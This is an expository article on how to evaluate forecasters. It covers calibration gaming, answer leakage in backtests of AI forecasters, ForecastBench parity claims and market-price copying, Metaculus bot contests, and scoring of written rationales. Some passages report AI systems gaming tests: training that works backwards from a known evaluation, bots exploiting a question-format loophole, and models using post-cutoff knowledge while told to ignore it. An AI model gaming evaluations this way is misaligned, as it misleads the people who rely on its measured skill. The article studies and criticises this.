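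Suppose a clinical trial will either succeed or fail. One model of the treatment gives success a 75% chance and another gives it 25%. A forecaster can accept a $45 fee to bet against one outcome, but he pays a $100 penalty if that outcome occurs. A charlatan who thinks the models equally likely would pay the penalty half the time, so he expects to lose $5 and refuses. An expert with the same belief can first run a pilot study that points to the correct model three times out of four. If he bets against the outcome that the study makes less likely, he pays the penalty only 3/8 of the time. He expects to make $7.50 before the cost of the study, so he accepts if the study costs less than that.

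However, a charlatan who is convinced that one model is correct expects to pay the penalty only a quarter of the time, so he accepts too, even if he is wrong. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to all experts can deter every charlatan, whatever he believes. Their contract also requires that experts don't mind risk and that the cost of learning has a known limit.

### Passing a test and scoring well

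These results apply only to tests that must pass everyone who knows the truth, including someone who knows that nothing can be predicted, so they don't make ignorance as good as knowledge. If rain is a coin toss every day, the best expert can do no better than forecast 50% each time, for a Brier score of 0.25. A rule that required a score below 0.20 would almost certainly fail her over a long record, so Sandroni's theorem does not apply to it and Hugo has no guarantee of passing. Many employers would be happy with that rule, because an expert who can't beat the baseline is of no use to them.

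In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) measure expertise by what remains of the Brier score after the calibration penalty is subtracted. Hugo can get that penalty close to zero by using finely spaced forecasts. In Alma's town he would then score about 0.21 at worst, which is what Alma scored. But the recipe gives him no way to tell which days will be wet, so he has no reason to expect a score as good as Bruno's 0.15.

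Hugo can do much better if he sees a rival's forecasts before giving his own. He looks up how often it rained on earlier days when the rival gave the same forecast as today's, and announces that frequency. Foster and Hart call this calibeating. If the rival were Cleo, who told wet days from dry ones but was poorly calibrated, Hugo would soon be saying 100% and 0%. He would beat her on a proper score, although everything he knows about tomorrow's weather comes from her.

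### Systems trained against a known test

An AI system can end up like Hugo without intending to deceive anyone, because training favours whatever improves the measured result. Perdomo and Recht describe a family of algorithms that work backwards from a stated evaluation, choosing each prediction to offset past errors. Researchers use this approach to build practical forecasting methods, as in *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (2026).

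How closely a trained system resembles a strategic forecaster depends on what its developers optimized. If they optimized only calibration, good calibration is little evidence of discrimination. The Brier score also rewards discrimination, which a system can't improve without using some information about the events, though that information may be a copied market price or a shortcut.

Hugo's recipe also needs a steady supply of outcomes. A system that answers 500 questions before any of them resolve can't correct its errors along the way. Good calibration is therefore more impressive in such a system, although the system may simply have learned from earlier questions how often the answer is yes.

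Foster and Hart suggest checking whether a forecaster's new errors tend to offset the old ones. They have in mind human forecasters such as the superforecasters, whose good calibration doesn't surprise them because it is so easy to achieve. Ines can also use a check that Hugo did not expect, since forecasts designed to pass one test may fail another. In the place where the weather usually repeats itself, she could take the days when he gave a 60% chance of rain and separate those that followed a rainy day from those that followed a dry one. If it rained on 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, he has missed a pattern that an expert would have used.

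If she announces this check in advance, Hugo can prepare by keeping separate gaps for days after rain and days after dry weather. But to be calibrated on both, he will have to forecast about 80% after rain and 20% after a dry day, which is what the expert says.

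## How leaked answers inflate the records of AI forecasters

Developers usually test AI forecasters on events that have already happened, because this kind of test, called a backtest, gives a score the same day. A live evaluation uses questions that are still open, so it can take months or years, and a newer system has often replaced the one under test by the time the answers arrive. *Backtesting with LLMs*, from FutureSearch, a company that develops AI forecasters, points out that nobody backtests human traders, because people can't forget what happened.

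A language model's training data end at a date called the training cutoff, so the model should have no information about later events. But answers can still leak through the training data, the search results, or the way researchers choose the questions.

### Answers hidden in the choice of questions

Suppose a researcher in 2025 collects questions from 2021 and keeps only those whose answers are already known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so nobody could have confirmed a yes by 2025. The question can be in the set only if she has died. A forecaster who knows when the researcher built the set can answer no with certainty, without knowing anything about the queen's health.

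A forecaster can also infer that an answer is yes from the fact that the question has already resolved. One dataset contained only questions that had resolved by January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. A no could not have been confirmed until 2036, so the answer had to be yes. A forecaster could answer at least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset this way, and at least 10% of those in another.

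If a forecaster would otherwise score 0.20, knowing the answers to 3.8% of the questions lowers the score to about 0.192, and knowing 10% lowers it to 0.18. For comparison, Dora's expected lead over Emil was only 0.01 when his forecasts were ten percentage points off. Nobody has shown that AI systems used this trick. Researchers can rule it out by keeping only questions whose deadlines have passed, but this removes most of the long-range ones.

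Questions that researchers write from news reports after the event can also give away their answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that in advance, so the answer is almost certainly yes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* reports that a small 2021 language model, without access to news, got more than 80% of one set of news-based yes/no questions right after training on earlier ones. It got 55% right on questions from Metaculus, where guessing would give 50%.

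### Search results from the future

Many AI forecasters search the web before they answer. In a backtest, developers often rely on a search engine's date filter to keep out later news. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested such filters on 393 resolved Metaculus questions in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They collected about 100 pages per question that Google's filter placed before the day the question opened, and did the same with DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. A language model then graded each page for later information. Its grades matched human checkers' grades on 76% of 134 sampled pages, and most disagreements were small.

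| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages containing later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one page of major leakage | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page giving the answer | 41% | 55% |

Major leakage here means enough later information to support a strong inference about the answer. The leak often came from an old page that the site had updated. For a 2021 question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, Google returned a database of launches that dated from 2017 but ran through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with a "related articles" box that mentioned a launch in December 2023. Checking the date on the page doesn't always help. One page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Even an omission can leak the answer, as when a timeline of conflict between the United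 States and Iran runs to 2025 and includes no war.

To measure the effect, El Lahib and colleagues gave different sets of pages to gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose training data ended before the questions opened. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with only clean pages, and 0.108 with only pages that had major leakage. Leaks probably help less in a typical backtest. The team used only 93 questions, all with at least one page that gave the answer, and did not mix the leaky pages with the far more numerous clean ones. Leakage was also less common for recent questions, affecting 27% of Google's pages for 2025 compared with 46% for 2021.

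A search engine can leak information even if every page it returns is old, because it ranks old pages using what people care about now. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a search for "wuhan" restricted to dates before December 2018, a year before the pandemic. The results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which few people outside the field had heard of at the time.

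Removing suspicious pages can also make a forecaster look better than it is. Suppose an article wrongly reports that a minister is about to resign, and its editors correct it a month later. A filter that detects the correction will discard the whole article, so the forecaster never sees the false report that would have misled it at the time.

### What a model remembers

A model that can't search may still have learned the outcome in training. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, test for this with events that nobody could have predicted. They gave a language model transcripts of companies' calls with investors from September to November 2019 and asked it to predict each company's risks for 2020. The term "COVID-19", which did not exist at the time of the calls, appeared in 6.8% of the answers. They also gave a model the biographies of candidates in close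 US House races and asked it to pick the winners. It was right 70–80% of the time in races with margins of 0.5% to 2%.

These tests can show that a model has used later information, but a model that passes them may have used it too. For example, a model that never mentions COVID-19 may still be using information about which companies did well in 2020. Removing company names doesn't solve the problem either, since a model could identify 70% of the companies from passages without their names.

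*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) offers a test that works for more ordinary predictions. The test measures how much a model recalls by giving it only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, then checks whether the model's forecasts are more accurate where recall is stronger. For Meta's Llama 3.3, the link between recall and accuracy disappeared for dates after the training cutoff, as expected if the model had relied on memory for earlier dates.

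### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Telling a model to forget everything after a certain date only partly corrects for leaked answers. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this instruction on nine models with 477 Metaculus questions. Some questions resolved before any of the models' training cutoffs, and the rest resolved after all of them. The models did better on the earlier questions, and telling them to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023 closed 48% of the gap.

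Reading a model's reasoning is a poor way to check for leakage. One model was certain that a new country would join NATO in 2023 and cited parliamentary votes held after the date when its knowledge was supposed to end, but such obvious slips were rare. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, more than 98% of it didn't mention later events, yet the gap remained. The gap was larger for models specially trained in reasoning (0.097) than for the others (0.067), even though the reasoning models mentioned later events slightly less often.

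*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which Gao and colleagues instructed language models to ignore what happened after a certain date. The instructions worked fairly well when a question asked directly for a later fact, but much less well when later events only influenced the answer.

Some of the remaining gap may not come from leakage. Even a model whose knowledge really stopped in January 2023 would probably forecast 2023 better than 2025. Human forecasters did about equally well on the two sets of questions (0.232 and 0.243), but they had current news for both.

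Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this is a general problem with comparing scores before and after a training cutoff. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so none of the answers could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, because a model knows more about the background to events soon after its cutoff. Anyone using the usual check would have mistaken this difference for leakage.

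Zhang and Stadie look instead for a sudden change at the cutoff, because background knowledge goes out of date gradually while memorised answers stop abruptly. To check the method, they trained two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, except that one copy's documents left out the outcomes. The method detected the difference. One document stating the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063.

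A partial leak can produce most of the improvement in score that a full leak would. Suppose a model would give an event a 40% chance without the leak, but a vague memory that the event happened moves its forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%. Its squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.09, which is three quarters of the reduction it would get from being certain.

Zhang and Stadie found one clear sign of leakage among the commercial models they examined, a jump of 0.078 at the December 2025 cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The estimate uses only 60 questions from before the cutoff. They found no significant effect in five other models whose scores had looked suspicious, but their tests could easily miss an effect smaller than about 0.05, and most differences between good forecasters are smaller than that.

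### A "superhuman" forecaster that failed a second test

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety announced a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* that it was 87.7% accurate on 177 past Metaculus questions, compared with 87.0% for the site's crowd. The bot used GPT-4o, which they took to have a training cutoff of October 2023, and searched for news with a date filter.

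Critics soon found problems with both safeguards. *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a test of the date filter on one of the announcement's examples, whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. The first result was an article dated August 2022 that contained updates from April 2024. Danny Halawi, who had built an earlier AI forecaster, pointed out that GPT-4o could identify Mike Johnson as speaker of the House. Johnson's election as speaker at the end of October 2023 was the subject of a Metaculus question.

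Halawi then ran the bot's code on 324 questions that had opened after November 2023. The bot's Brier score was 0.195, against 0.141 for the crowd. A gap of 0.054 over that many questions is very unlikely to be luck. It undermines the claim that the bot was as good as the crowd, but it doesn't prove that leakage produced the original result, since the new questions may have been harder for the bot in other ways.

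The bot's original lead was tiny in any case, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against the crowd's 0.0952. Without a final adjustment to its probabilities, the bot would have scored 0.0999 and lost. In *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, FutureSearch asks whether the bot would still have won if the crowd's forecasts had received the same adjustment. FutureSearch acknowledges a commercial interest in the answer. The article also criticises three other papers from 2024 that claimed or suggested human-level forecasting, one of which compared AI forecasts with the crowd's on just 31 questions. These criticisms apply to systems from 2024 and do not show how well newer ones forecast.

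### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to use only questions that resolved after the model's training cutoff. Developers should leave a margin of a few months, because published cutoffs may be inexact. But new models have recent cutoffs, so only a few months of questions remain, and success on these short-range questions may not carry over to long-range ones. Using an older model allows a longer test period, but the backtest then measures a worse forecaster than the one people will use.

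To keep leaked answers out of search results, FutureSearch saves 10,000 to 20,000 web pages for each question while it is still open, and its forecasters later search only those pages. A set of 1,500 questions requires about 15 million pages. The developers have to wait for the answers the first time, as in a live evaluation, but they can then reuse the archive until they adopt models whose training data cover the same events.

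Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Hindcast*, avoided the wait by using an existing archive of 18 million Reddit posts and comments. They tested nine older open-weight models on 216 Polymarket questions and let them see only posts written at least a day before each market closed. Searching improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine, in one case from 0.234 to 0.179. So search can help without leaks, unlike in the experiment with gpt-oss-120b. However, Ye and colleagues kept only questions on which the archive had strong evidence, judged partly by how well it supported the actual outcome. This may have favoured questions where searching leads to the right answer.

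Other developers let their systems search the live web but add more filters. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) combined a date filter, a language model that checks for leaks, date limits on data tools, and a block on the sites used to resolve the questions. A second model still found information from after the cutoff date in 1.5% of the remaining search results. At that rate, a system that reads 50 results per question would see at least one leak on about half of its questions if the leaks were spread randomly. They probably cluster on certain questions, though, and many may not help the system forecast.

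Live evaluation is the only one of these methods that rules out leaked outcomes completely, because the outcome doesn't exist yet when the system makes its forecast. But a developer who wants to compare ten versions of a system can't wait six months for each result, and live evaluation can't use the backlog of resolved questions that makes backtests convenient.

### The case for backtesting

Some developers who backtested carefully have also done well live. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) reported in *AIA Forecaster* that a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater matched superforecasters in a backtest whose search results they had checked for later information. The system was then nearly as accurate as market prices on open prediction-market questions. This live test had only 64 questions, which by the formula for Dora and Emil is enough to reliably distinguish a perfect forecaster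 from one who is 35 points off. Foresight-32B, which its developers trained on past questions and tested with a strict cutoff, later reached first place on a live sports leaderboard.

These successes suggest that a careful backtest need not be badly misleading. They are weaker evidence that backtesting makes forecasters better, because people hear more about the systems that succeeded, and some developers who don't backtest have also stayed competitive. Zhang and Stadie conclude that researchers can keep using backtests if they have a trustworthy comparison, such as a similar model that can't have seen the answers. (Stadie also worked on the Bridgewater system.)

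Backtests are most useful for choosing between versions of the same system, since a leak that helps both versions equally won't change which one scores higher. But a leak may help one version more. If one version reads ten pages per question and another reads a hundred, the second will find more pages that give the answer, and it may score higher even if its judgment is no better.

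## Whether AI forecasters add anything to the prices they are shown

Testing AI systems on open questions keeps the outcomes from leaking, but it doesn't stop the systems from copying other people's forecasts. Many open questions have a market price, which is often more accurate than any forecast a forecaster could make alone. ForecastBench, a large live test of AI forecasters, includes these prices in many of its questions, so a high score may reflect the traders' judgment more than the system's.

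### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, releases 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from published statistics. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, give the example of whether the Philippines will have more riots in a certain month than its average over the past year. The other half are market questions from prediction markets and forecasting websites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. In the main contest, each market question comes with the price from about ten days before the forecasts are due. (On sites where people forecast without trading, the crowd's forecast serves as the price.)

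The human forecasts come from a single round in July 2024, when 39 superforecasters took part, so newer AI systems have answered different questions. To compare them, the institute adjusts each score for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the due date. If that price was 60% and the event happened, the market's score is 0.16. A forecaster who said 70% scores 0.09, or −0.07 after the adjustment, and one who matched the market's 60% gets zero. Dataset questions have no price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how well other forecasters did on them.

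The institute then converts the result to the Brier Index. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define the index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so perfect forecasts score 100 and a constant 50% scores 50. They first described the index as a proper scoring rule, but the Forecasting Research Institute corrected this after a reader pointed out the mistake. The correction doesn't affect the rankings, because a lower Brier score always gives a higher index.

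### The claim of parity

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives a p-value of 0.41 for a system from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, about 41% of the time.

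On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, which no AI had done before. The institute considers these questions the better test of human-like skill, because many concern one-off events, while dataset questions favour a system that can look up a lot of data quickly. It also cautions that the human forecasts are two years old, that the statistical comparison with them becomes less reliable over time, and that the results may shift as more questions resolve. The confidence intervals overlap so much that the evidence fits equal performance better than an AI lead.

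A week later, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline has not changed since 2024. It added that the superforecasters in that round worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas the company's own forecasters work in teams. According to its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, about eight people answered each question, under severe time pressure, compared with at least 16 in a typical commercial project. So even if the claim of parity is right, it doesn't show that AI matches superforecasters at their best.

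The superforecasters beat the market prices of July 2024, and their margin is still a fair record of what they did. But comparing it with an AI system's margin over the prices of 2026 assumes that both sets of prices were equally hard to beat. The comparison favors the superforecasters if markets have become more accurate since 2024, and the AI if they have become less accurate.

Another objection comes from a superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, who warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". Something like this may have happened in March 2026, when four Google DeepMind systems ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, but three had dropped below them by mid-April. By July, however, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters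 there. That is harder to attribute to luck, although many of the submissions may succeed or fail together because they answer similar questions.

Good Judgment also complains that many of the questions are about data. Even some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, depend mostly on published measurements. AI may therefore have reached parity only on questions of this kind, but a bank that wants to know where inflation is heading may care about such questions.

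A new round with superforecasters, planned for autumn 2026, would settle some of this. The institute does not appear to have published any results from it by early December.

### What repeating the price would score

Good Judgment's most serious objection is that the best systems may be copying the prices they are shown. Bastani and colleagues found in 2025 that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. On 26 of 122 questions, its forecast was exactly the displayed price.

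In August 2026, the pseudonymous writer Dominus calculated how a system would score if it always copied the price in its prompt. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) starts from the difficulty adjustment, which gives zero to a forecaster who repeats the due-date price. The institute converts this to a Brier Index by adding back the average difficulty of the market questions, which was 0.0769 in August, so that forecaster scores 100 × (1 − √0.0769), or about 72.3. But the price in the prompt is about ten days older, and its Brier score is 0.0076 worse. A system that repeats it scores 100 × (1 − √0.0845), or 70.93, which Dominus calls the copier line. Readers can't tell whether Dominus has a stake in the dispute, but they can check the numbers because the data and code are public.

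| Forecasts on market questions | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| The institute's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeating the displayed price | 70.9 |
| Repeating the due-date price | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Best AI system (Cassi) | 76.6 |

Cassi's one-point lead over the superforecasters corresponds to a Brier score difference of only 0.005. Cassi's Brier score was 0.0220 better than the due-date price, and the superforecasters' was 0.0173 better. The superforecasters' figure comes from just 57 resolved questions.

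The index can change even when nobody's forecasts do. The superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their lead over the market stayed the same. It fell because the newly resolved questions were harder for the market, and the institute adds that average difficulty to everyone's score. In April, Good Judgment's superforecasters still led the best AI system by 80.3 to 75.8. Simply repeating the due-date price would have scored about 76.3 then, so the best AI did slightly worse than the market.

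Dominus also compared 527 entries, some dating from 2024, with the market. The analysis randomly resampled each entry's questions 2,000 times to estimate how much luck could change its average. After a correction to keep the false discovery rate to 5%, 442 entries did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better. Without the correction, only Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) did significantly better. But 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market, and even if none of them had a real advantage, about two would look significantly better by chance.

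Dominus argues that Cassi's system and the superforecasters should be tested without the correction, because other people had singled them out beforehand. This is convincing for the superforecasters, whose reputation came from earlier tournaments, but less so for Cassi's system, because the institute singled it out for its high score on many of the same questions.

The test behind the figure of 442 uses adjusted scores, which compare entries with the newer due-date price, although Dominus describes these entries as worse than the price they were shown. A system that copied the displayed price perfectly could therefore count as significantly worse than the market. This standard is reasonable for systems that can look up the latest price, but harsh for models that can't search. On the published leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries (75%) scored no better than a system that copied the displayed price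 would.

The institute ran some models twice on the same questions, with and without the price, which gives the clearest evidence of what the price contributes. Seeing the price raised their typical score from 51.5, hardly better than answering 50% every time, to 68.1. They would have scored 70.93 by repeating the price unchanged, so their changes mostly made the forecasts worse. These were plain models that couldn't search for news. Systems like Cassi's, which run searches and combine the forecasts of several models, may do much better without a price.

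### When copying is good judgment

Some of the best systems give forecasts very close to the market price. For one anonymous entry in the top 30, 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of it. This doesn't prove that these systems copy the price, because about half of the market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where independent forecasts may also be close together. For example, two people who separately consider whether anyone will walk on Mars by 2030 may both answer 1%.

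Copying can also be sound judgment. A forecaster who knows no more than the traders should usually repeat the market's price if the market has a good record. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." The name of an earlier Cassi entry, "ensemble_2_crowdadj", suggests that it adjusted its forecasts using the crowd's. That would be reasonable, because combining a price with other evidence is part of forecasting well. Relying on the price becomes a problem when a client asks about something that has no market, such as whether a supplier will miss a delivery.

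A forecaster can also add information to a price without beating it. Suppose the market gives 50% on every question, while a forecaster says 90% on half of them and 10% on the rest. The events she puts at 90% happen 60% of the time, and those she puts at 10% happen 40% of the time. Her Brier score is 0.33, much worse than the market's 0.25. But anyone who reads her 90% as 60% and her 10% as 40% would score 0.24, better than the market.

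*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) measures this contribution. It fits a statistical model that predicts outcomes from the price alone, then adds the forecaster's probability and measures how much the model's log score improves. The overconfident forecaster above would improve it by 0.02 per question. Across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, from July 2024 to May 2026, AI models improved it by about 0.001, and newer models did no better than older ones. Superforecasters improved it by about 0.09 in their only round.

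The comparison with humans covered only 23 people and 56 questions, and Vaticinus Research develops its own forecasting systems. Systems that outside teams had built to do research and use tools added slightly more to the price than plain language models did, though the difference was not robust. The result is good evidence that plain language models add little to a price, but it doesn't settle whether the same is true of systems like Cassi's.

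Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times backtest on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system did as well as the market, but in explaining one forecast it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment contrasts this with its superforecasters, who gave a 100% chance of a rate cut in September 2025 when the market was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but this is weak evidence of better judgment, since someone who always rounded 93% up to 100% would usually be right. The Federal Reserve meets eight times a year, so the backtest covered only about 14 decisions.

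The superforecasters also did better than Polymarket in the November 2026 US Senate elections, according to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). Over 16 races, their Brier score was 0.086 against Polymarket's 0.101, or 0.108 against 0.130 if the Republican won in Alaska, where the count was unfinished. But they had given Democrats a higher chance than the market did in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and Democrats won all three. One correct judgment about the national mood could therefore explain much of their lead.

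### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

Metaculus runs live contests between its professional forecasters and AI systems (bots). It hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them, but the bots can still look up prices on other sites. In the spring 2026 contest, ten professionals had three days to answer each of 99 questions, such as whether the AI company Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on May 1. They could read and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots answered during the last hour and a half of those three days, so they had slightly more recent news.

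Metaculus combines the professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another. It chooses the bots by their results on separate questions, so the luck that helped them qualify doesn't carry over into the comparison. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

using the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. If the bots gave it 57% and the professionals gave it 60%, the bots score −5.1.

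| Contest | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, gives a p-value of 0.935 for the professionals' average lead of 0.26 points over the bots. Two equally good teams would usually finish further apart than that. The average and the p-value imply the interval in the table, so the summer data fit a six-point lead for the professionals about as well as a six-point lead for the bots.

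A contest can easily miss a real difference, especially if it has few questions. In late 2024 the bots trailed by 8.9 points, and that gap wasn't significant either, but they lost the next two contests by about 18 and 20 points. To show that two forecasters are equally good for practical purposes, researchers have to decide in advance how small a gap counts as equal, then show that the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that limit. With a limit of five points, the spring result would just pass and the summer result would not. For the same reason, the p-value of 0.41 on ForecastBench can't establish parity by itself.

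It is much clearer that the bots have improved since 2025 than that they now equal the professionals. The intervals for April–June 2025 and spring 2026 are far apart. Individual results have also moved in the bots' favor, with nine of the ten professionals ranking above every bot in spring but only four in summer. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, so choosing good bots also matters a great deal.

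The two sides can forecast differently even when the average is near zero. In spring the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. The bots did better on questions that asked for a number and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, though there were too few of each type to be sure.

On some of those numerical questions, bots could gain points without knowing more about the subject. For example, Metaculus had set up a question about how many aircraft Airbus would deliver to allow fractions of an aircraft. Some bot makers noticed and put all their probability on whole numbers, which raised their scores. The professionals had to enter their forecasts by clicking on screen, so they couldn't easily do the same. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it finds them.

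In the Metaculus Cup, bots and members of the public compete on the same leaderboard. A bot from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026 (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). On August 20, while the summer Cup was still running, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares these placings to exhibition results and doesn't think they prove that bots are as good as human forecasters.

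De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, mainly because they can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board. Such documents could give a system information that the market price doesn't yet reflect, if few traders have read them.

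## Whether written reasons reveal good judgment

A probability doesn't show how the forecaster reached it. A bot that gives a candidate a 57% chance may have read the election board's documents or copied a market price, and it gets the same score either way. Many tournaments therefore also ask for a rationale, meaning written reasons for the forecast. Process-based scoring grades how a forecaster reached a judgment, either alongside or instead of how it turned out.

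### Judging a decision by its outcome

People who know how a decision turned out find it hard to judge the reasoning separately. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students gave this decision 0.85 on average if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died. Across all the paired cases, they rated decisions that turned out well 0.70 points higher than those that turned out badly.

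The students knew everything relevant that the physician had known, so the outcome should not have affected their ratings. Outcomes can be fair evidence when the decision maker knew more than the person evaluating the decision. If a surgeon takes a risk and the operation succeeds, she may have noticed something in her examination that justified the risk.

In the original study, each student saw both versions of a case, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, showed each of 692 people only one version of the heart case. The effect was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, up from 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. Even people who said that outcomes should not count rated the successful decision 0.64 standard deviations higher.

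It is also a mistake to judge a forecast's reasoning by a single outcome. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes two language models that were given the same articles before a football match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal in June 2025. GPT-4o put the chance of a draw at 20%, citing Madrid's missing players and new coach. Gemini 2.5 Flash put it at 13%, and its explanation treated these problems as minor. The match ended 1–1, but this is weak evidence about which model weighed the articles better, because GPT-4o's probability for a draw was only about one and a half times Gemini's.

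### Rewarding the process or the result

An organisation worried about outcome bias might reward its forecasters for sound reasoning and ignore their results. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) tested this approach during the final year of the Good Judgment Project's tournament. They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to groups and followed them for ten months. They judged one group on accuracy, another on how well its rationales followed a checklist of good practice, and a third on both. The checklist included looking up how often similar events had happened before.

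The forecasters judged on accuracy did better than those judged on process, and the gap grew over time. But reading the process group's rationales improved other people's forecasts more. Forecasters judged on both were more accurate than the process group and wrote more useful rationales than the accuracy group. Chang and colleagues had expected a checklist to discourage forecasters from experimenting with new methods. They acknowledge that a different checklist might have worked better.

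The checklist made people write more. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues report on trained forecasters who worked alone that year. Those judged only on process averaged 62 words per rationale and those not judged on process averaged 46, but the two groups were almost equally accurate.

De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that having to explain one's method improved judgments on relatively simple tasks, but not on complex tasks in which people had to interpret several cues in combination. Predicting whether a government will fall looks more like the complex tasks. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* (2017) reports the finding stated in its title.

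### Counting words

Written reasons might show who is already accurate, even if rewarding good reasons doesn't make people more accurate. The first large studies of this used programs that count words. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) compared the 500 best and 500 worst forecasters in a sample from Good Judgment Open. The best wrote longer rationales, quoted outside sources more often, and used less emotional language. They also wrote more about the past and less about the present and future. Phrases such as "it seems unlikely" were typical of good forecasters, while "it will be" was typical of bad ones.

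A program given only the text correctly identified whether a forecaster was in the top or bottom group about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That test left out everyone in the middle. When Zong and colleagues compared the top thousand with the bottom thousand, which included nearly everyone in the sample, accuracy fell to about 65%.

Karvetski and colleagues looked for two habits that psychologists associate with good judgment. One is using a comparison class, a set of similar past cases that shows how often something happens. When a tournament asked in 2019 whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile, one forecaster wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of such a missile had been in 2017, which is a first step toward estimating a probability. The researchers trained a program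 to recognise comparison classes from words such as "last", "average" and "year". The other habit is weighing opposing views, which a second program detected from words such as "however".

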